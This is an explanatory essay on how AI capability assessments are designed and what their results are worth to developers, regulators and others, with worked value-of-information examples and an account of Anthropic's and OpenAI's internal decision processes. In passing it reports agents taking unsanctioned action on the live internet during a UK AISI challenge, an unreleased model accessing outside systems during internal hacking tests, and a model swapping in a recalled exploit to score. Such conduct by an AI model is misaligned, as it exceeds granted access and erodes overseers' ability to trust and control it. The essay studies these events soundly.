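# Whose decisions give AI capability assessments their value

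## What a capability assessment is and who acts on the result

A capability assessment is a structured test of what an AI model can do, including what it could do for someone intent on harm. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, government institutes run them to advise ministers and warn the public, and specialist firms run them alongside both. The tests cover subjects from biology to AI research, but computer security is the plainest example. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model, if given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them, even in many well-defended systems and without a human directing each step. *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026),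 from the rival developer Anthropic, describes five attacks that an unreleased model built against widely used software such as browsers and operating systems.

Quite different people could act on that finding:

- The committee that decides a developer's releases could hold the model back, or let it out only with stronger filters on hacking requests.
- A regulator could demand the test records and check whether the developer's protections match them.
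- A minister could pay for hospitals and water companies to replace old software before attackers get equally good tools.
- An export-control official could reconsider which countries may buy the chips that train and run such models.
- An insurer could raise the price of cyber cover or narrow what it pays for.
- A business buyer could set the model to work on flaws in the firm's own code, and install security updates faster.
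- A voter could hold the finding against a candidate who sees no need for AI laws.

But none of them can do much with the finding alone. The insurer would want to know how often the attacks succeed and what they cost, while the release committee has to know whether the filters work. A test result's value to each of them (its value of information) depends on whether it could change what they do, which in turn depends on how the testers ran the test.

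### How testers run an assessment

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) divides an assessment into the ability in question, the tasks, the system under test, the inputs, the scoring and the analysis of results. Choices about each part can change the final score substantially.

Testers start with a set of tasks that stands in for the real activity they care about. The simplest security tasks are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. A cyber range simulates a whole network. UK AISI (the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI models) built one called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Other testers use real products. FrontierCyber, a test set from the security firm Irregular,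 consists of current off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws.

Old tasks can leak into a model's training data and make the test unreliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards, gives an example from ExploitBench, a public set of 41 past flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. But in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw, and exploited that instead. OpenAI suspects that such recall inflated the score, and built a second set from flaws made public after the model's knowledge cutoff.

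Assessors also have to choose which version of the model to test. The public version normally has safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters on requests, to stop people from using the model's dangerous abilities. On one set of tests with prompts designed to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Measuring the underlying ability requires removing the safeguards. OpenAI does this for some tests by using a "helpful-only" version of the model, and UK AISI switched off the cyber safeguards for its latest range tests.

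The difference can be large. Astra scored 48% on a test of spotting errors in laboratory procedures, and 63% after OpenAI adjusted for questions the model had refused. The lower score is closer to what an ordinary user would get, while the higher one is a better guide for someone worried about a thief who copies the model and removes its refusals.

Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's full ability with prompts, tools, extra training or more attempts. Too little of it makes a capable model look harmless. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, at first exploited 5% of the memory flaws in a security benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better software tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart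 conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda, similarly states that most risk evaluations lean towards underestimating the worst case.

This matters most to a reader who hopes to rely on a model's failure on a test. Such failures can still be useful, at least where the worry is misuse by people. Barnett and Thiergart concede that evaluators in that case need only be better than the attackers at getting results out of the model, but they doubt that current evaluations meet even that standard. A state's intelligence service would be hard to outdo.

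Scoring rules matter almost as much. ExploitBench gives partial credit for progress towards a working attack, whereas ExploitGym, a larger set of 869 challenges, gives none unless the model takes control of the target through the intended flaw. The same set of runs can also be scored in different ways. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, which could honestly be reported as 30% or 69%. The score should also be reported with the budget, because the model was still improving when it reached the institute's cap of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

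Testers then need something to compare the score with. For the laboratory test above, OpenAI had 12 scientists with PhDs answer the questions and used the 80th-percentile expert's score, 36.4%, as its reference point. Comparing a model with an earlier one is cheaper. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* records that Astra solved 86 of FrontierCyber's 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular groups these challenges by how hard it predicts they will be. The predictions were imperfect, since Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" group but only 30% of the "Medium" one. Neither model solved anything in the top group, "Elite". Trend tracking means repeating such measurements on successive models, with comparable tasks, to show how fast an ability is changing.

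The report is the last step, and it may change after publication. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the original test. A reader citing a figure months later should check the change log first.

### Capability, propensity and risk

Capability is what a model can do. Propensity is what it tends to do when nobody has told it to, or when somebody has told it not to. Risk is the chance and scale of harm, which also depends on who uses the model, what access they have and how good the defences are. Press coverage often treats the three as the same thing, and people can make bad decisions when they use evidence about one to judge another.

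The results on Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest cyber range, measure only capability. The range simulates a company network with serious security controls and no deliberately planted way in. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. Because the testers had told the models to attack, the results don't show whether either model would break into anything unasked.

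A capability assessment can show what models do beyond their instructions. In July 2026, UK AISI ran one security challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, according to its *Incident Report*, an AI agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. That rate of about 8% should not be applied to everyday use, because the institute had deliberately left internet access open and disabled some safety filters.

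A model's general ability is apparently a poor guide to whether it will behave well or badly. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' standing in a popular ranking of general ability with a score for how seldom they chose dangerous tools, and found a correlation of only about 0.10. The models in that study are now a year old or more, but the finding fits the distinction between capability and propensity, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) traces to a 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues. Showing that a system can complete a task reveals little about when it will attempt it. Propensity is also harder to measure. Testers can put a model in a situation where it seems able to misbehave unseen, but, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, good behaviour there proves little if the model has recognised the test.

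A test score measures risk even less directly. Zorz lists how Zero Energy differed from a real attack: safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching, the goal was narrow, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended. The network was also small and ran entirely on its owner's premises, which is now unusual. Some of these differences made the attack easier than it would be in practice, but others may have made it harder, since a human expert steering the model might have done better than the model alone.

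Risk can also rise when attackers' abilities have barely changed. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a sharp increase in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Yet attackers used no new weaknesses, and in the agency's view their tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. Attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, partly because capable models were cheap to download. An insurer pricing next year's policies needs to know about these changes far more than it needs a range score.

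Marginal capability is what a model lets a user do beyond what other available tools and models already allow. OpenAI once tested whether Astra could design DNA sequences better than Ledidi, a free design program. Astra won about 11% of the time, so on that task someone who already had Ledidi would have gained little from the model. OpenAI has since retired the test because it scored designs against another program's predictions rather than laboratory results. Marginal capability also shrinks over time. UK AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Restricting a closed model may therefore delay access to its capabilities by only months, although the institute warns that it cannot predict from this result whether open models will match the latest jumps in capability.

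Which of these a reader needs depends on what they control. An export-control official will mostly want to know about capability, because a foreign state that obtains a model can remove its safeguards. A business about to give an AI agent free access to its files should care a good deal about propensity. The release committee has to consider all of them.

### Gating and informing assessments

A developer uses a gating assessment to decide whether to train, release or restrict its own model. An informing assessment is meant for people outside the developer, who decide on laws, controls, insurance, purchases or votes.

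Gating works through a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a policy, law or company rule requires a different action. Most large developers have published safety policies that use such thresholds. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes these policies as nested if-then commitments, in which the developer applies safeguards it chose beforehand if a model's tested abilities cross a threshold. These commitments are still largely untested under commercial pressure.

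For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, develop working attacks on unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. No single score settles whether a model meets this definition. OpenAI's own experts watched Astra break into a hardened operating-system kernel within 12 hours, while Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI weighed the evidence and judged that Astra had reached the threshold. It had acted on a weaker finding a month earlier, before testing was complete. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company could not rule out Critical ability, so it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its tighter security rules.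 Because tests supply only lower bounds on a model's ability, "cannot rule out" seems a sensible standard for holding a model back, though it will sometimes hold back a harmless one.

Legislators often prefer a compute threshold, a legal or policy trigger set by the number of computing operations used to train a model. A law might require a safety filing for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Compute thresholds are attractive because a developer can count operations before anyone tests the model, but the count is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do.

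An informing assessment isn't tied to a particular decision in this way. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, aims to give governments, industry and the public a shared understanding, and leaves them to decide what to do. Both kinds of assessment may use the same tasks. OpenAI based its classification of Astra partly on Irregular's FrontierCyber results, which anyone can now read on Irregular's website. There they inform insurers and security managers who have no say over the release. The type of assessment depends on how the results are used, and a designer who has only one use in mind may leave out what other readers need.

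### Who tests, who pays and who acts

Developers do most of the testing of their own models. They have the earliest access and can train special versions to test, but they also have a product to sell. Government institutes test models too. UK AISI is a directorate of Britain's science and technology department, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is the AI testing unit in the US Department of Commerce. Other tests come from independent evaluators such as Irregular and SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra's biological abilities before release. Their independence is limited because they can test an unreleased model only as deeply as its developer lets them. In its write-up, Irregular thanks OpenAI for the depth of evaluation it was able to conduct.

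The tester, the payer and the person who acts on the result are often different people. British taxpayers fund UK AISI and OpenAI built the models that the institute ran on Zero Energy, but much of the work of acting on the results falls to security staff in firms that had no part in the test. The NCSC addressed these staff directly in December 2026, opening *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* by telling all organisations that progress in AI changes their calculation of risk. Those staff did not choose the tasks, and a range without cloud services may resemble their own network only slightly. More generally, Carro and colleagues say that evaluators tend to follow existing practice, which may not match what decision-makers need to know.

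People outside the developer also see less of the evidence. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group had a full safeguards report when it made its recommendation on Astra, and OpenAI's leadership then decided that the model's safeguards were sufficient for release. The system card gives the public a summary of that report and omits details that might help an attacker.

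## Working out what a test result is worth to a decision

Anyone planning a test can estimate beforehand what its result will be worth to a particular decision. The method comes from statistical decision theory. *Decision frameworks for restoration & adaptation investment*, a study of spending on the Great Barrier Reef, traces it to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's work at Harvard in 1961, which appears in their book *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*. They measured the value of information as a gain in expected utility. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, Ronald Howard, who published *Information Value Theory* in 1966, defined it as the most the decision-maker should pay for the information. Both definitions give the same answer for someone who only wants the lowest average loss.

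The calculation needs a list of the actions open to the decision-maker, a list of the ways things could turn out, a probability for each of these before the test (the prior), and the loss from each action in each case. The planner works out the expected loss of the best action without the test, then the expected loss when the decision-maker can choose after seeing the result. The difference is the value of information. Write L(a, s) for the loss from action a in situation s, and E for the expected (probability-weighted) value. For a perfect test, which always reveals the true situation:

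Value of perfect information = minₐ E[L(a, s)] − E[minₐ L(a, s)]

A real test gives a result r that only shifts the probabilities, so the decision-maker picks the best action for each possible result:

Value of imperfect information = minₐ E[L(a, s)] − Σᵣ P(r) × minₐ E[L(a, s) | r]

*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from public health. Suppose an authority will adopt a plan to halve traffic pollution only if it prevents more than 500 strokes a year. The best estimate is 375, so the authority does nothing. Research that put the true figure at 300 would be worth nothing, because the authority would still do nothing. If the true figure were 700, the research would be worth 200 strokes a year, the number prevented beyond the 500 needed to justify the cost.

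### A developer deciding on safeguards

Suppose a developer thinks its new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If the model is dangerous and the developer releases it without safeguards, the harm is a loss of 100 units. Safeguards cost 5 units and prevent the harm. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes the developer counts harm to other people as its own loss.

If there is no test, releasing the model without safeguards has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10. Installing safeguards has a certain loss of 5, so the developer installs them.

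With a perfect test, the developer pays for safeguards only when the model is dangerous. The developer's expected loss is then 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5, so the test is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. The developer should not pay more than that for any test of this model.

Suppose the test catches 80% of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones (its false positive rate).

| Result | Probability of this result | Chance that the model is dangerous | Expected loss without safeguards | Loss with safeguards |
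|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17 | 0.08 ÷ 0.17 = 47% | 47 | 5 |
| Negative | 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.83 | 0.02 ÷ 0.83 = 2.4% | 2.4 | 5 |

The developer installs safeguards after a positive result and leaves them out after a negative one. Its expected loss is 0.17 × 5 + 0.83 × 2.41 = 2.85, so the test is worth 5 − 2.85 = 2.15. If the test costs more than that, the developer should install the safeguards without testing.

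A test with a sensitivity of 50% and the same 10% false positive rate is worth nothing to this developer. It comes back negative with probability 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.86, and the chance that the model is dangerous is then 0.05 ÷ 0.86 = 5.8%. The expected loss without safeguards is 5.8, which is more than the loss of 5 from installing them. The developer therefore installs them after either result and loses 5, as it would have without testing.

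The developer has still learned something. A negative result lowers the chance of danger from 10% to 5.8%, and a positive one raises it to 36%. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) argues that AI governance is fundamentally about confidence in a decision given the evidence, not about measuring a property of a system. That is close to the value-of-information view, but extra confidence in a choice the developer was going to make anyway is worth nothing by this calculation.

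### The same tests for a legislator

A legislator faces the same model, with the same prior and possible harm, but the only protective measure available is a law that imposes a loss of 30 units on society. Without a test, the expected loss is 10 from doing nothing and 30 from passing the law, so the legislator does nothing.

The 50% test can change that. The probability of a positive result is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14. After a positive result, the chance that the model is dangerous is 0.05 ÷ 0.14 = 36%. Doing nothing then has an expected loss of 36, compared with 30 for passing the law, so the legislator passes it. After a negative result, the expected loss from doing nothing is 5.81, so the legislator does not pass the law. The expected loss with the test is 0.14 × 30 + 0.86 × 5.81 = 4.2 + 5 = 9.2, so the test is worth 10 − 9.2 = 0.8.

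For a resident who would suffer the harm but can't prevent it or prepare for it, the expected loss rises to 47.1 if the 80% test is positive and falls to 2.41 if it is negative. The average, 0.17 × 47.1 + 0.83 × 2.41, is still 10. The result can't change what the resident does, because only one action is available.

| Test | Value to the developer | Value to the legislator | Value to a resident who cannot act |
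|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 4.5 | 7 | 0 |
| 80% sensitivity, 10% false positives | 2.15 | 2.9 | 0 |
| 50% sensitivity, 10% false positives | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The resident may still want to know the result, and may have a right to. But an assessor who hopes to help residents has to identify something they can do with the result, such as voting or moving their savings, or get it to someone who can act for them.

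### Designing a test around the decision

Each reader's best action changes at some probability of danger. In this example, that threshold is the cost of protection divided by the harm, which is 5 ÷ 100 = 5% for the developer and 30 ÷ 100 = 30% for the legislator. A test is worth something only if at least one of its results can move the reader's estimate across the threshold. The tasks should therefore be set at a difficulty that separates models that warrant action from models that don't, because a test that every new model passes, or that every model fails, won't change anyone's decision.

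Information also tends to be worth most to someone who is already close to switching from one option to another. Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, studied choices between a safe option and a risky one whose value follows a bell curve. There, an imperfect test comes closest to the value of a perfect one when the decision-maker is indifferent between the two options. Further from indifference, its value can drop quickly. Bickel's example is an oil well with an expected value of $10 million and a standard deviation of $20 million. Perfect knowledge of the well's value would be worth $3.96 million to a risk-neutral company. By Bickel's formula, a seismic survey with a correlation of 0.5 to the true value is worth only about a fifth of that, or $0.83 million, well short of its $2 million price.

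The next design choice is which mistakes to avoid. Most tests produce a score, and the assessor decides how high it must be to count as positive. Suppose a low pass mark catches 95% of dangerous models but also flags 30% of safe ones, while a high mark catches 60% and flags only 1%. To the developer, the low mark is worth 2.68 and the high one 0.66, because it loses 100 from a missed danger and only 5 from a false alarm. To the legislator, the low mark is worth nothing, because a positive result would mean just a 26% chance of danger, which is too low to justify the law. The high mark is worth 3.93 to the legislator. The assessor can serve both with the same test runs, but only by publishing the scores as well as a verdict.

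This bears on a dispute about whether a model should have to be shown to be safe or shown to be dangerous. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites Righetti's view that a model which fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. The 80% test fits that view, since a model that fails it has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous and a model that passes is still slightly more likely to be safe than not. Miotti and Wasil reply that developers should have to give positive evidence of safety, as firms in other high-risk industries do. A developer that waited for proof of danger would release a model with a 47% chance of causing 100 units of harm in order to save the 5 units that protection requires. When protection requires so little, whoever wants to go without it should have to show that the model is safe. The case for demanding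 more evidence of danger is stronger for the legislator's law, which is more burdensome.

The timing of a test result can matter as much as its accuracy. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) compares the speed, cost and certainty of two hypothetical toxicity tests for a chemical that might kill people. The quick test takes a year, costs $5,000 and narrows the estimate of the chemical's toxicity to a 10,000-fold range. The slow test takes five years, costs $5 million and narrows it to a 100-fold range. For a regulator that acts only when it is confident that the risk exceeds a fixed target, the slow test would be worth more if results arrived immediately, at $36.7 billion against $31.4 billion. When the delays are counted, the slow test is worth $23.1 billion and the quick test $28.9 billion.

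They also considered a regulator that weighs costs against benefits and can act immediately on its best guess. For this regulator, the quick test was worth about $7 billion, but waiting for the slow one made matters $2.3 billion worse than not testing, because people remained exposed in the meantime. These figures depend on the assumptions, including a population the size of America's and very little prior knowledge of the chemical.

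A decision-maker can often avoid that loss by taking precautions now and revising them later. Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose the developer's safeguard costs and the possible harm are both spread evenly over a year, and the 80% test reports after six months. A developer that can remove its safeguards at that point pays 2.5 for the first half of the year and expects to lose 1.425 in the second, for a total of 3.925. A developer that has to fix its safeguards for the whole year at the start loses 5, so the option is worth the difference, 1.075. Publishing a model's weights gives up the option to add safeguards later, since the developer can't add filters to copies on other people's computers, and a test result that arrives after publication is worth nothing to the decision to publish.

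### Where the calculation becomes unreliable

The prior of 0.1 was an assumption, and nobody knows the right figure for a new kind of model. A planner can at least repeat the calculation for several priors, as here for the 80% test:

| Prior probability of danger | Value to the developer | Value to the legislator |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.27 | 0 |
| 5% | 3.33 | 0 |
| 10% | 2.15 | 2.9 |
| 20% | 0 | 8.8 |
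| 50% | 0 | 6.5 |

Two people who agree about a test's accuracy can reasonably disagree about whether it is worth running if they differ on how likely the danger is. A developer that thinks there is a 20% chance of danger should install safeguards and skip the test.

But people don't always need to agree on the prior. At any prior between about 5% and 66%, the legislator should pass the law if the 80% test is positive and not otherwise. A worried legislator and a fairly relaxed one could therefore commit to the same rule before seeing the result. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track*, a call for research proposals from a philanthropic funder, makes a similar point about developers' if-then commitments. People with quite different beliefs about AI progress can support such a commitment because the promised action depends on what the tests find.

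In the standard calculation, information never has negative value, because the decision-maker can always ignore it. But some people can't settle on a probability, or even on a range. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) find that information can have negative value when the odds are unclear, depending on the decision-maker's attitude to that ambiguity.

The list of actions may be incomplete too. *Value of Information*, a LessWrong post by a graduate student in operations research, notes that decision analysis usually assumes a complete and unbiased model of the problem. In choosing a career, for example, finding the options is probably harder than picking one. AI policy is often like this. An assessor in 2026 can't list the laws that a parliament will debate in 2028, and so will tend to undervalue tests that could inform those laws. The best response is probably to keep detailed records,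 including failed runs, costs and settings, so that someone with a new decision can set a new pass mark without repeating the tests.

Publication can also bring in people who weren't decision-makers when the test began. A parliament with no interest in AI might take up the subject after an alarming result. If publication had a one-in-twenty chance of bringing in a legislator like the one above, the 80% test would be worth another 0.05 × 2.9 = 0.145. That is a small gain for one legislator, but it could add up across many countries. This reasoning is also easy to abuse, because an assessor can justify almost any test by imagining enough future readers.

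Each calculation so far has counted one reader's losses, and adding these up across readers can mislead. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) imagined people who trade claims on next year's corn but cannot produce any more of it. A trader who alone knows what the weather will be can sell the claims that will turn out worthless and buy the ones that will pay. If everyone knows, prices adjust at once and nobody ends up with more corn, so the community should pay nothing for the forecast. Public knowledge becomes useful once people can also choose what to produce, because they all shift their investment to what will pay. Private knowledge still doesn't help the community, because the informed trader keeps investing in the wrong crop while other people, who don't yet know it will be worthless, still pay more for it.

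Similarly, an investor who sees a hacking result early could profit by selling a software company's shares, even if nobody fixes the software. Publishing the result lets the company's customers protect themselves, but it can leave other people worse off. Firms that would have shared a risk through insurance may be unable to once everybody knows which of them is exposed, and attackers can read the report too. The developer in the example gains 2.15 from the 80% test without publishing anything, so it has to justify publication separately, by weighing the benefit to other defenders against the help to attackers.

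### The objection that test results change nothing

Some critics think this calculation gives current tests a value of zero. In *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals for better tests until April 2025, with grants of $200,000 to $5 million. It gave three reasons: governance proposals depend on knowing what models can do, disagreements about AI risk often stem from disagreements about capabilities, and people need a clearer picture of what the most advanced models can and can't do.

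A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum rejected all of these arguments for evaluations. The commenter wrote that evaluations feed into governance that doesn't work, because the developers' safety frameworks are "safety-washing", and that disagreements about capabilities only help people put on a show of disagreeing about risk. The commenter also argued that nobody needs to know more about current models to respond appropriately, since tests like Cybench (hacking tasks) and RE-Bench (AI research tasks) support no "decision-relevant conclusions".

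The post's author replied that the results were not mainly for developers, and that voluntary frameworks should not govern releases in the long term. On this view, the quality of the frameworks mattered little to the call for proposals. The author also thought that many sceptics of catastrophic risk were sincere. The author considered Cybench and RE-Bench useful but imperfect proxies for abilities central to serious threats. No one could work out exactly what to do from their results, but the results gave some evidence about the likelihood of a catastrophe and were already used in developers' policies and wider governance proposals. The author accepted that tests would have to become harder and more robust before people could rely on them.

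The commenter seems to think the danger is already high enough to act on. The test is worthless to someone in that position, as it is to the developer with a prior of 20%, but it may still be useful to a legislator with the same prior who is considering a costlier measure. The reply is right to name an audience beyond the developers, but it would have been stronger if it had also named an official, a choice open to that official, and a score that would change the choice. As a general claim about capability assessments, the objection is also less convincing now, given OpenAI's pause on some of its internal work with Astra.

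A better argument for the critic is that decision-makers may see a result and disregard it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that other priorities may override accurate findings. This can leave the developer worse off than if it had never tested. Suppose it drops its safeguards whenever the 80% test is negative, but under commercial pressure also ignores half of the positive results. Its expected loss is then 2 from dangerous models the test missed, 4 from dangerous models the test caught but the developer released unprotected, and 0.425 for safeguards. The total is 6.425, compared with 5 for a developer that never tests and always installs safeguards. Testing becomes the worse option once the developer ignores more than about 30% of positive results.

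## Who inside an AI developer acts on a dangerous capability finding

A developer that tests a model and then ignores evidence of a dangerous capability can end up worse off than one that never tests. Whether it ignores the evidence depends a good deal on who in the company hears about it and whether anyone can make them act. Most large developers set this out in a published safety framework. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

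### From the testing team to the decider

Anthropic records dangerous capability findings in a Risk Report. Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's own subject experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff look for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks outside experts for comments. The report and the internal comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for training and release. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between them.

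After that decision, the report goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel of trustees that Anthropic set up to be independent of its shareholders. Both must approve the report only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. A second opinion makes sense there, because any developer can make the same claim by pointing to the others.

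Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group uses one report on capabilities and another on safeguards to judge how much risk remains.

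These arrangements are changing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, the same month and passed the work to other groups.

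| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the report | Internal subject experts | Internal staff (the Preparedness team no longer exists) |
| Advises | Other staff, and usually outside experts | Safety Advisory Group |
| Decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership |
| Checks the decider | Board and trust, whose approval is necessary only for a case built on marginal risk | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
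| What the board sees | The decision, the full report and internal comments, after the decision | Enough to oversee leadership's decisions |

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council, were responsible for approving the response to a dangerous capability finding. The company has since revised the framework.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each launch. This gives the authors some independence from the product schedule, but a model can come out between reports. Anthropic therefore promises a separate analysis whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has publicly analysed. For a model that only its staff use, it allows itself 30 days to publish the analysis after concluding that the risks are significantly higher, so employees could be working with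 the model for weeks before anyone outside the company reads about it.

### What the decider can do

The decider has about six options, which can be combined, and each calls for different evidence:

- Release the model as it stands. This needs a failure on the dangerous tasks despite serious elicitation, or good evidence that the model's marginal capability is small.
- Add safeguards. The decider has to know which requests lead to harm, how often people get past the present filters, and how many honest users a stricter filter would block.
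- Limit access to vetted customers. The useful finding here is that the ability helps defenders too, since otherwise there is hardly anyone worth letting in.
- Keep the model internal. Staff may give it access to the company's own code and computers, so the decider needs evidence about its propensity to misbehave and about how much the monitoring misses.
- Delay training. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so this decision rests on trend tracking and an honest estimate of when the protections will be ready.
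- Strengthen security against theft. The relevant score is the one with safeguards removed. Results from mock attacks on the company's own network matter just as much.

OpenAI's framework links some of these options to its thresholds. If a model reaches the "High" level, OpenAI promises not to deploy it until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. At "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. That is why OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra before its release.

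In August 2026 OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model learns by trial and error, guided by rewards. eWeek reported that an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during internal hacking tests, and that the company was tightening network access and permissions across its research systems.

### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic's handling of its Mythos models in 2026 is the clearest case of findings changing a release. In the spring, it let only a handful of organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, the model from UK AISI's network-attack tests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* says that Anthropic thought no existing safeguards were sufficient, and that the company said wider access would depend on whether it could build better ones.

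Less than three months later, it released Fable 5 to the general public. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched alongside it for a small group of security specialists and infrastructure providers, with some safeguards lifted. In Fable 5, filters pass certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that lacks the ability to complete the dangerous ones. (The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 raised a separate question, about export controls.)

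Mythos still had the dangerous ability after those months. In one Anthropic test, it needed only 31 minutes to write an attack on an already published flaw in the core of Windows. The new evidence was about the safeguards, which Anthropic's staff and outside testers had tried to break before the launch. A test designer who had planned only capability tests would have had nothing to offer the people making the second decision.

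Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative, so the filters would also send some legitimate scientific and security work to the weaker model. Anthropic expected fewer of these mistakes over time.

A developer that holds back a valuable model has a strong reason to build good safeguards quickly, but an equally strong reason to decide that its safeguards are good enough. Fable 5 went on sale at twice the price of Anthropic's Opus models, and Anthropic itself judged when the condition for wider access had been met.

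### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy set out levels of capability, each with matching safeguards, and committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI explains. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a policy that makes no such unconditional promise.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do safety research. Anthropic accepts that this has not happened yet, but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

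What Anthropic recommends for developers in general can differ widely from what it commits to itself. For a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic thinks developers should be able to make a strong case that even a well-funded group could not steal the model or trick it into helping. That would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, a demanding standard. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, applied to a wider range of uses, and policy advice on detecting such threats.

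Another difficulty with the old promise was that the tests had stopped giving clear results. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on assessments more subjective than it would like. It is awkward for a company to promise to stop at a threshold when nobody can say for certain where it is. But the timing also fits a less charitable reading, that the company gave up the promise just as keeping it was about to become expensive.

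Anthropic still makes two conditional promises, which apply once it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the AI research threshold. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. It concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether either situation applies, so these promises may rarely lead to a delay.

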